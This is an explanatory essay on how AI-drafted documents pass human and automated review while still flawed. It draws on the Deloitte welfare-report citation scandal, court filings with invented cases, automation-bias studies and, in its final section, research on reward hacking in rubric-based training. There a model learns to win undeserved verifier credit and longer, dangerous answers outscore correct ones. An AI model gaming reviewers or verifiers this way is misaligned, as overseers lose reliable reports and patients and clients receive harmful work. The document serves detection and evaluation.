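# AI-written work that passes institutional review but fails the people it is for, and how to detect it

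## What a review gate is and how it fails

A review gate is a check that a document or decision must pass before it takes effect. Examples include a partner's signature on a legal memo, a doctor's sign-off on a clinical note, peer review of a paper, and the scoring of an answer against a marking scheme. Institutions set up gates because the people who depend on a document usually cannot judge it themselves. AI systems now write many of the documents that reach these gates, and some of those documents pass but still mislead or harm the people who rely on them.

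### Three everyday gates

Suppose a tenant asks a law firm whether she can end her lease early. An AI system drafts a memo, a partner reads and signs it, and the tenant acts on it. She is the person served, meaning the patient, client, pupil or citizen whom the reviewed work should help. The partner's signature should guarantee that the cases in the memo exist and support the points they are cited for, that no important contrary authority is missing, and that the advice fits her particular lease.

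In a clinic, software may record the consultation and draft the note. The doctor who held the consultation then reviews and signs it. The patient, whom the note is meant to serve, may never read it, but the next doctor, perhaps in another hospital, reads it and prescribes from it. So the signature should guarantee that the note is accurate about whatever matters for treatment: it includes the drug allergy, gives the right dose, and describes only examinations that took place.

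Feedback on a pupil's essay can go through a review gate without a formal sign-off. An AI system writes the feedback, and a verifier, either a teacher or a second model, scores it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The criteria are that the feedback quotes a passage from the essay, names a strength, proposes a next step and keeps an encouraging tone. Feedback that scores high enough goes to the pupil. Approval should guarantee that a pupil who follows the advice will write better. But feedback can meet all four criteria and still misread the essay's argument, and the pupil may then spend an evening rewriting her best paragraph when it didn't need correcting.

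All these approvals amount to a promise about substantive quality, which means how far a piece of work is correct, complete and usable for its purpose, apart from how it looks. Reviewers seldom have time to check that directly. A partner with twenty minutes looks at structure, tone and whether the citations seem familiar. Each of these is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what matters. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) call the mistake of treating a proxy as the real thing "proxy displacement", and their examples include fluent legal citations that readers took for valid authority. They collected their 28 cases of AI in use (the body of the paper counts 25) to support a position, so the collection doesn't show how common the mistake is.

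Mondal and Bhardwaj would also judge the work by its effect on the person using the AI system. They define the system's utility as what a person can do after using it minus what they could do before, and they want it measured over time and separately for different people. For the pupil, this means looking at the next essay she writes without help. The outcome is what happens to the person served after the work is approved and used. Better substantive quality usually leads to a better outcome, but the tenant's landlord may give in even if the memo is bad, and a patient with a perfect note may still get worse.

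### What the reviewer has to deliver

Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, treats a review gate as a contract that fixes in advance what evidence and tools the reviewer may use, which version of the policy applies, how far the reviewer's authority extends, and what a finished review must contain. Canale wanted to know when software could carry out corporate reviews of purchasing, security and system design, but the definition fits a partner's signature well enough. Under this definition, a reviewer can refuse approval and still have done a correct and complete review, but a review that ends in approval fails if it omits a defect that must be reported.

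Even a careful reviewer can fail if the available evidence lacks the information needed to apply the policy. Canale argues that no reviewer can meet the contract in that case, and that its terms must allow the reviewer to request more information or abstain. A verifier who sees the feedback without the essay cannot discover that the feedback misreads the essay. Similarly, a colleague who signs on a doctor's behalf cannot strike out an invented examination as she could, because the colleague was not in the room.

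Documents often pass through several gates in a row, and small failure rates add up across any such series. Canale ran three language models as reviewers on 300 synthetic projects, each requiring a series of specialist reviews. The best model met the full standard in 94.98% of single reviews, but it met that standard in every required review for only 76.92% of projects. The models worked from tidy, structured facts under rules that Canale supplied, so these percentages don't show how well human reviewers would do.

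### Verdict against true quality

A review gate can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets seriously flawed work through, and a false rejection stops sound work. The other two possible results, approving sound work and stopping seriously flawed work, are correct. The table shows all four results for a hypothetical gate that receives 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are seriously flawed.

| | Seriously flawed (100) | Sound (900) |
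|---|---|---|
| **Gate stops the draft (51)** | 33, correctly stopped | 18, false rejections |
| **Gate approves the draft (949)** | 67, false approvals | 882, correctly approved |

The catch rate is the share of seriously flawed items that the gate stops or corrects, here 33 out of 100. It includes corrections because a partner who finds a bad citation will often fix the memo and sign it, so the firm's log shows an approval even though the gate worked. This example counts every correction as a stop.

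The tenant wants to know the chance that her approved memo is seriously flawed, rather than the gate's catch rate. That chance is 67 in 949, or 7.1%, compared with 10% if there were no gate. The gate removes a third of the flawed drafts, which lowers her risk by less than most people would expect from a signature.

Suppose the drafts now have smoother prose and perfectly formatted citations, but 100 in 1,000 are still seriously flawed. Reviewers who relied partly on appearance now catch 10 of the flawed drafts instead of 33, and still stop 18 sound ones. They approve 972 drafts, of which 90 (9.3%) are flawed. The approval rate has risen from 94.9% to 97.2%, even though the gate has lost most of its ability to catch flawed drafts.

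A manager who sees only the approval rate could easily read the rise as good news, and it might be. If the drafting system had improved so that only 26 drafts in 1,000 were seriously flawed, the original reviewers would also approve 972 of the 1,000 while working about as well as before.

| | Starting point | Drafts only look better | Drafts are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed drafts | 100 | 100 | 26 |
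| Flawed drafts caught | 33 | 10 | 9 |
| Sound drafts stopped | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Drafts approved | 949 | 972 | 972 |
| Flawed among approved | 67 (7.1%) | 90 (9.3%) | 17 (1.7%) |

The algebra is short. Write *p* for the share of drafts that are seriously flawed, *c* for the catch rate and *r* for the share of sound drafts that the gate stops. Then

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*r*.

At the starting point this is 1 − 0.033 − 0.018 = 0.949. The institution knows the approval rate from its own log, but it does not know *p*, *c* or *r*, and one equation is not enough to determine all three. The approval rate rises both when drafts improve and when reviewers get worse, so the institution cannot tell from approval figures alone whether the gate works.

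More detailed logs are of limited help. Suppose someone goes through the 51 stopped drafts and finds that 33 deserved to be stopped. That shows the reviewers were right about two times in three when they objected, but the 67 false approvals are among the 949 approved documents, which nobody has a reason to reopen. Finding them requires information from outside the gate. An auditor can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, and count how many the reviewers catch; arrange a blind re-review, in which second reviewers know neither the first verdict nor who wrote the work; or track what happens to the people served.

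The catch rate can also mislead on its own. A gate that blocked every draft would catch 100% of the flawed ones but be no use to anyone. Canale raises a similar objection to automated reviewers that pass every case to a human. They may avoid unauthorised approvals, but Canale argues that any evaluation has to report how much of the work they cover as well as how well they do it.

### Accident, selection and deception

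The 67 false approvals in the first table could have had quite different causes, and the cause affects how the number will change next year.

Some flawed work passes review by accident. The reviewer may be tired, or may check the parties' names and skip the dates. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can also affect reviewers of AI drafts. In these cases, nothing pushes the flaws towards the reviewer's weak spots, so the catch rate should stay much the same as long as the drafts, reviewers and workload do.

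Selection works differently. Imagine that a firm tries two drafting tools for a quarter. Both produce seriously flawed memos one time in ten, but the second tool writes better prose, so partners catch only 10% of its flawed memos, compared with 33% of the first tool's. The firm compares approval rates, finds 97.2% for the second tool and 94.9% for the first, and buys the second. Everyone involved wants good memos and the tools have no goals of their own, yet the firm has picked the tool whose mistakes its partners are more likely to miss. This outcome required only that drafts vary, that the choice of tool depend on passing review, and that some flaws be harder to see than others.

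Resubmission has the same effect inside a single firm. Suppose that a stopped draft goes back to the AI system, which rewords it but leaves the flaw in place, and that each new reviewer has the same 33% chance of catching the problem. Of 100 flawed drafts, 33 are stopped the first time, about 11 are stopped twice and about 4 are stopped three times. About 96 get through within three rounds, even though the reviewers are no worse at catching the flaw. Real reviewers talk to each other and explain what was wrong, so the number still blocked would normally fall more slowly. Training a model on reviewers' approvals is selection on a far larger scale, because each round of adjustment makes the kind of output that passed more likely. This can happen even if the model doesn't represent the reviewer or the flaw.

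When testing a gate, gaming therefore means raising the chance of passing without a matching gain in substantive quality, whether or not anyone intends it. Researchers who compared proxy failures across many fields expressed a similar view in an interview with the University of Bonn (2023). They think a basic principle of information or control is at work, and that using a proxy itself creates a "pressure" on the measure.

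Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people or systems aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart was making a narrower point about money. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the law first appears in his paper on British monetary management for the bank's conference in Sydney in July 1975. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, repeat the original claim, that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it as a means of control. Central banks had targeted the measures of money that tracked national income most steadily, and the relationships then broke down. A first-person account, apparently Goodhart's own, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation. Goodhart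 (2007), in *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, was just as modest about the credit he had received for undermining monetarism with it. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examination performance in 1997, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*. The social scientist Donald Campbell had meanwhile reached much the same idea by studying public programmes: the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, puts Campbell first and treats Goodhart's discovery as independent. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, who separate several mechanisms under the one name, say more cautiously that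 Campbell arguably has precedence.

The remaining route is deception, which people tend to think of first. Somebody who knows that the work is flawed, or does not care, arranges for it to pass. The Bonn researchers give an example from colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid for each rat tail as proof of a dead rat. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, presumably left alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

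Hennessy and Goodhart model how rational people respond to a published scoring formula. Each person can inflate any input to the score at a cost, and does so until further inflation would cost more than it gains. If the cost rises with the square of the inflation, an input with weight *β* and cost parameter *c* is inflated by *β*/*c*, which raises the score by *β*²/*c*. Applied to a rubric, this means that doubling a criterion's weight quadruples the false credit it attracts. In the simplest version of the model, everyone gains the same false credit, and the scorer can cancel it by subtracting a constant from every score. People still bear the cost of inflating, because anyone who stopped would score lower than the rest. This correction assumes that the scorer knows the cost of manipulation, that the cost is the same for everyone, and that there are past cases from before anyone had a reason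 to manipulate. A partner reading memos can't rely on any of these assumptions.

The routes can also combine. An associate may notice that a citation looks doubtful and send the memo up anyway because memos from this tool always pass. The failure then involves both selection, which made the flaw hard to see, and the associate's intent, but the firm logs the memo as another approval.

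## How flawed AI work gets past human reviewers

The lease memo and the 1,000 drafts in the last section were hypothetical. One of the best-documented real failures of review involved a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025. Freedom-of-information requests have since uncovered many of the emails and letters behind it, which show several ways reviewers miss flawed AI work.

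### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that suspend welfare payments when recipients miss their obligations. The review was meant to serve those recipients, who needed to know whether the system treated them lawfully. It cost A$440,000 according to Tadros and Karp (2025), *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, or A$439,000 according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

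The department published the 237-page final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of and whose title was outside her field. He told the Associated Press he knew immediately that the book was either invented by AI or "the world's best kept secret". Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the media, according to the agency's story on Castanet, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

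On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about four doubtful sources in the report. That day, Deloitte told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Emails released by the department show that the journalist raised a more serious problem five days later. The report quoted "Justice Davis" in the Amato case, a leading challenge to Australia's earlier "robodebt" scheme of automated welfare debts. The judge's name is Davies, she never wrote the quoted words, and her orders have no paragraph 25 or 26, where the report placed them. The case number given in the report belonged to an unrelated migration dispute.

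Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse software code. Deloitte's staff had also used it at the end of the project for two tasks they regarded as publishing work: shortening an existing summary of the Amato case, and completing and formatting the citations. Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later the firm's chief executive gave a different account in a letter of apology, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts may be partly true. If staff checked the output and missed errors, they need a better way of checking, but if they skipped the check, the firm has to enforce it.

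In a letter of 8 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of its A$440,000 fee. The instalment was A$97,587.11 including tax, about 22% of the fee. In October, finance officials told senators that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The US$290,000 in the Associated Press story is the value of the whole fee, not the refund. A corrected report appeared on 3 October, and the department's web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records further corrections on 3 February 2026.

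Nobody has shown that the false references harmed a welfare recipient. Both versions of the report severely criticised the system and made the same recommendations, and the invented quotation, about officials needing evidence for a debt, favoured recipients if anyone. But the report was close to an audit of legal compliance, so a false statement of law in it gives anyone who dislikes its findings a reason to dismiss them. The department itself warned Deloitte that the errors could undermine the report's credibility.

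Other public bodies have had similar problems. Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador for nearly C$1.6 million. The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited papers that do not exist. The firm said it had used AI for a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations. South Africa's government withdrew a draft AI policy because of unreliable references, and reports by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, drew criticism for the same reason.

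### Polish no longer costs much

Rudge said that Deloitte had cited his colleagues' work without reading it, using it as "tokens of legitimacy". Citations used to be evidence of careful work because they took effort to produce. Someone who supplied 140 tidy footnotes had probably spent days with the sources, and faking them would have been tedious. A reader can infer quality from such a feature only if careless authors find it harder to produce than careful ones do, and language models have removed most of that difference.

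Legal citations are especially easy to imitate. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects court decisions about invented material, told the news agency AFP that citations always follow the same format, so an AI system can fill in the template. He added in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that no lawyer knows every past case, and that the only way to find out whether a case exists is to look it up.

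Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the loss of this signal in job applications on Freelancer.com, an online market for contract work. They scored how closely each application was tailored to the advertised job. Before language models arrived, employers were willing to pay substantially more for workers with well-tailored applications, but afterwards they were not. They then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Compared with the market before language models, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the weakest fifth 14% more often. These two figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, and a freelancer's application is much shorter than a legal memo.

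Research manuscripts show a similar change. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) studied papers that scientists had posted online before peer review. Complex writing used to go with a higher chance of publication, but among papers that appeared to be written with AI help, it went with a lower chance. The researchers had to infer AI use from the text, which is an imperfect method. Publication is also only a proxy for substantive quality, because it depends on reviewers' judgment.

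Neither study tested partners or doctors signing off on work, but the results suggest that a reviewer who learned over twenty years that careful prose meant careful research is now relying on a rule that no longer works, perhaps without realizing it.

### Checking the footnote but not the source

On 1 July 2025, three days before Deloitte's final report was due, an official sent the firm a list of twelve "initial formatting issues". Nine were about broken links in eleven footnotes, and three were about page numbers. In the list, the official did not question whether any source existed. This was only a formatting check, and other officials may have read the report for content, but the invented book still got past review.

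After the newspaper asked questions, the department went through the footnotes again and searched for each source. This time it marked many entries for review because it could not find the article, report or speech cited. The search needed little knowledge of welfare law, so anyone could have done it in July.

A reviewer can confirm that a cited source exists and still miss that it doesn't support the claim. The report cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support redesigning the software in modules. The journalist objected that Carney's article argues against excessively restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and replied that modular software would leave more room for human assessment. To settle that dispute, a reviewer would have to read the article and compare it with the recommendation.

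The corrections raise the same doubt. Deloitte had cited the nonexistent Crawford book on six different pages, each time with specific page numbers. It replaced all six citations with a single real book chapter and gave no page numbers. The chapter may support all six statements, but it looks more like Deloitte searched for a reference to fit the existing text. In a similar US case, Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, lawyers deleted invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that rested on them. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

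Errors of this second kind are common in court. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors. Invented citations made up 53%, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. A reviewer who confirmed only that each cited case existed would miss nearly half of these errors. The true share may well be higher, since a judge can spot a missing case more easily than a subtle misreading.

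### What the page leaves out

Reviewers can miss an omission because there is no sentence to check. The first version of the Deloitte report did not mention generative AI. The department knew about the tool for analysing code, but it told Deloitte in September that nobody had informed it that AI had caused the citation errors. It also noted that Deloitte had admitted its staff broke the firm's policy on telling clients about AI.

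The corrected version disclosed only some of the AI tools Deloitte had used. Deloitte's list of changes includes a new methodology passage about the code-analysis tool, but doesn't mention the tools that had formatted the citations and shortened the court case. A reader would naturally connect the disclosed tool with the errors. Rudge did, and told Tadros and Karp that the recommendations could not be trusted because AI had done the core analysis. In its own letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte blames the publishing work instead.

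Omissions are more dangerous when the document is the lasting record of a conversation. Social workers in Britain increasingly use AI tools that transcribe a meeting and draft the case notes. A February 2026 study of these tools by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on 39 interviews and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. The institute found that authorities were adopting the tools because of money pressures, staff shortages and paperwork, and that they put efficiency savings ahead of evidence about the effect on vulnerable people.

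A passage quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* warns that AI tools create new ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences. The institute found that social workers take full responsibility for the output but disagree widely about how accurate the tools are and what it means to keep a "human in the loop", a person who checks the work before anyone uses it. If a child tells a social worker that she is afraid to go home and the draft note leaves this out, a manager who approves the note will see a record that looks clear and complete. Only someone who attended the meeting or has a recording of it can catch the omission, and the social worker may be reading the draft at the end of the day, after five other visits.

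The interviews record how staff describe their work, but they don't measure how many notes are wrong. The people who use the tools also find them beneficial. Writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) says that transcription could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care, but that poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences. Every minute of proper review reduces the time saved. The institute called current evaluation of the tools "limited and light-touch" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*), so councils may not know how much time would be left.

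### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers may defer to a machine's suggestion even when they can see all the evidence themselves. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this automation bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that was presented as an AI system's but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

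| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these images wrong. The experiment was small, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and a system that is wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust after some weeks in a real clinic. Categorizing an image also differs from reading prose, but in an experiment described in a later section, doctors missed errors in AI-drafted messages to patients too.

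A Louisiana case shows how deference to AI can undo a review that has caught errors. A lawyer used Claude, an AI chatbot, to write a brief, and a law clerk caught invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, believed it had, and filed the new version without reviewing it, according to AFP. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were missing from the rulings cited or misrepresented. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer US$1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. This is the resubmission problem from the first section, except that no second reviewer saw the revised draft before it reached the court.

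A person can also rely on AI output without meaning to use AI for drafting. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the newspaper said it understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory.

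### Too little time and too many signatures

When a firm produces more documents without adding reviewers, each document gets less review time on average. If a drafting tool triples the firm's output, for example, a twenty-minute review shrinks to less than seven minutes. The partner may still sign every memo, so the sign-off log won't show that reviews got shorter.

Tight deadlines have a similar effect on a single document. The email that listed the broken links in Deloitte's report went out at noon on a Tuesday and proposed that the department send its comments by the end of Wednesday and that Deloitte deliver the final version on Friday. The report had at least 141 footnotes, which would take nearly twelve hours to check at five minutes each. Officials may have had more time to read earlier drafts, but Deloitte used AI on the citations at the end of the project, so those drafts might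 not have contained the errors. People tend to regard formatting as harmless and see no reason to reread the text afterwards.

Well-staffed law firms can also miss AI errors. On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court that contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner raised the errors, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The firm's list of its mistakes ran to three pages, the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports. A partner, Andrew Dietderich, told the judge that the firm had not followed its own protocols or properly reviewed the citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for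 AI Hallucinations* (2026). Emergency motions leave little time for checking, but the firm did not blame the deadline. It rechecked its other filings in the case and found no further errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

Adding reviewers helps only if they check the work themselves. Three reviewers who each have an independent 33% chance of catching a flaw will together catch it about 70% of the time. If two of them sign because they assume the third has checked, the chance falls back to 33%, but the three signatures still reassure the next reader.

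A federal court in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order after a law clerk used generative AI on the draft. At least one person should have read the order carefully before it was issued. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), it cited an appeal decision that does not exist, misidentified parties, invented legislative text and relied on declarations by fictitious people. The district court later said that the original draft should never have gone onto the docket. In October 2026 an appeal court threw out the preliminary injunction in the case and sent the litigation to a different judge. We can only infer what the clerk, the judge and the court staff each assumed about the others, but anyone who had compared the order with the case file would have seen the wrong names.

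Something similar seems to have happened between Deloitte and the department that hired it. In August 2025, Deloitte asked the department to approve a press statement defending the report. A senior official declined because the statement relied on Deloitte's own assurance processes. That was sensible, but the department had relied on much the same assurance when it published the report.

### Counting the court cases

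Charlotin's database is the usual source for how often this happens in court. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. By late December 2025 it held about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill.

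Most of the American entries are of little use for studying professional review. In 885 of them, the person responsible had no lawyer, so probably nobody reviewed the filing before it reached the court. Lawyers were involved in 587. By Vaquill's count of the database, there were only 4 entries involving lawyers in 2023 and 14 the following year, but 207 in 2025 and already 361 in 2026 by 10 October.

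The number of cases may have stopped growing. Legal Reader reports that Charlotin's database had 574 American cases from the first half of 2026, against 526 from all of 2025. LawDistrict projected 1,200 to 1,300 by the end of the year. But Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters. Both reports can be true if the number of cases was very high in the first quarter. The fall may have happened because lawyers started checking more carefully, perhaps in response to new disclosure rules. But judges may also have grown tired of writing about the problem, and recent decisions can take time to enter the database.

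These totals cannot be turned into rates because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings courts receive, or how many contain errors that no one challenged. Specialist software does not remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialist legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures do not account for errors that lawyers remove before filing.

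A bad filing doesn't always lead to a bad outcome for the client. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits, even though their credibility is badly damaged.

### Human drafts contain errors too

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that people have always misquoted judges and cited articles they hadn't read. Some mistakes in the Deloitte footnotes are ones a tired person could easily make, such as crediting a report to the wrong Senate committee or mixing up two authors' names. If AI drafts contain fewer errors than the human drafts they replace, the people served might be better off even if some AI drafts fail badly.

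The cases in this section can't show how often reviewers miss flawed AI work. They establish that invented sources pass through law firms, consultancies, government departments and courts, and researchers have found them in scientific papers as well. But these cases became public because an outsider noticed something, while errors that a reviewer corrected privately never appear in the press. The cases also over-represent invented sources, which anyone can prove false with a search, because bad arguments supported by real cases rarely make the news.

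A fair comparison would randomly assign ordinary tasks to people working with AI and people working without it. Both sets of drafts would go through the usual review, with the same reviewers and deadlines as normal. Experts who did not know how each draft was written would then check the approved documents in full, including for omissions. The study would compare the share of approved documents in each group that are seriously flawed, because counting errors in the drafts alone could give the wrong answer.

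The example in the first section shows why. There, 100 of 1,000 human drafts were seriously flawed, as were 7.1% of those approved. If AI drafts are better, with only 80 in 1,000 seriously flawed, but their polish cuts the catch rate from 33% to 10%, reviewers catch 8 flawed drafts and approve 72. If they still stop 2% of the sound drafts, 7.4% of the approved documents are flawed. The number of seriously flawed drafts has fallen by a fifth, but the client's risk has risen slightly. With a catch rate of 20%, the client's risk would have fallen, so the result depends on the catch rate, which hardly any institution has measured for its own reviewers.

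Courts at least have opposing lawyers with a strong reason to look for mistakes, as Sullivan & Cromwell found. The tenant with the lease memo has no opponent checking the advice until she has acted on it and her landlord objects.

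## How training against a rubric exploits its gaps

In the cases so far, the drafts happened to have flaws that hurried reviewers tend to miss. Training can make a draft's flaws match reviewers' weaknesses much more closely. Developers often train a language model to score well on automated review before any customer uses it, so a hospital that buys the finished system gets drafts shaped by many rounds of that review.

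### From rubric to training signal

Software can check a sum or run a program, but no simple test can check a discharge letter, which tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which treatment to continue. Developers therefore write a rubric for each task and have a second model apply it. One round of training has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16.
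2. The verifier marks every criterion as met or not met for each answer.
3. A formula turns these marks into a score between 0 and 1.
4. The training software compares each score with the average for that prompt. It adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The quality of the letter affects training only through the verifier's marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for step 3 as

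score = [ Σ *w* × *g* over desirable features + Σ |*w*| × (1 − *g*) over faults ] / Σ |*w*| over all criteria.

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, positive for a desirable feature and negative for a fault, and *g* is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. An answer earns credit for each desirable feature it has and for each fault it avoids.

Suppose the rubric for a discharge letter lists nine items to include, such as the diagnosis, the test results and the date of the next appointment, and one fault to avoid, a wrong dose. Each item included earns one point, and so does avoiding the fault. A short, correct letter that includes six of the nine items scores (6 + 1)/10 = 0.70. A long letter that includes all nine but doubles the dose of a blood thinner scores (9 + 0)/10 = 0.90. If a batch of 16 contains eight of each, the average score is 0.80, and training makes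 the dangerous letter more likely because it scores above that average.

The verifier made no mistake in this example, but the penalty had too little weight. With a penalty of weight *W*, the short letter would score (6 + *W*)/(9 + *W*) and the long one 9/(9 + *W*), so the short letter would win only if *W* were greater than 3. The penalty for a fault has to outweigh all the extra items that a longer answer can satisfy. It also works only if the verifier detects the wrong dose, which it can't do without the patient's prescription. If the verifier misses the error, the long letter scores 1.00.

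### When the verifier gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wanted to distinguish real improvement from a rising score. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the answers against the same rubrics, but the training did not use its verdicts.

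On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. An institution might well accept a verifier that scored 83% on this test, but training changes the answers and favours whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and asked what share of that new credit the panel rejected:

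exploitation rate = Σ *w* × *N* × *J* / Σ *w* × *N*.

*N* is 1 if the credit is new, and *J* is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the verifier newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and all three models reject 65 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

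By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel judged that the model had not met about two-thirds of the criteria for which the verifier had newly given it credit. This rate excludes older credit, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of all the model's credit was false. The rate started at 39%, and some of that was probably ordinary verifier noise, so the rise matters more than the level. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

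Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors. The weak-verifier model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, even though its training score kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but the scores in their table give 19%. The strong-verifier model finished at 0.316.

To find out how the verifiers went wrong, the researchers had other models explain and sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. They fell into three groups of similar size, which are easy to illustrate with the discharge letter:

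- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. The letter should give the new dose and explain why it changed, but it gives only the dose.
- In 34.6%, the verifier credited something that the answer never stated. The letter should tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen. It mentions a bleeding risk, and the verifier treats the advice as implied.
- In 29.4%, the verifier accepted something related but too vague. The letter should name the type of heart failure and says only "heart disease".

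The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Anyone testing an automated gate can therefore check for these errors in advance, for example by submitting answers that meet only half of a two-part criterion.

### When the rubric leaves faults out

Even a perfect verifier would judge only what the rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model they had trained with the strong verifier to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The paper's table of results without ties gives 86.3% and 82.2%, and shows that on 70% of those prompts the panel chose the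 trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

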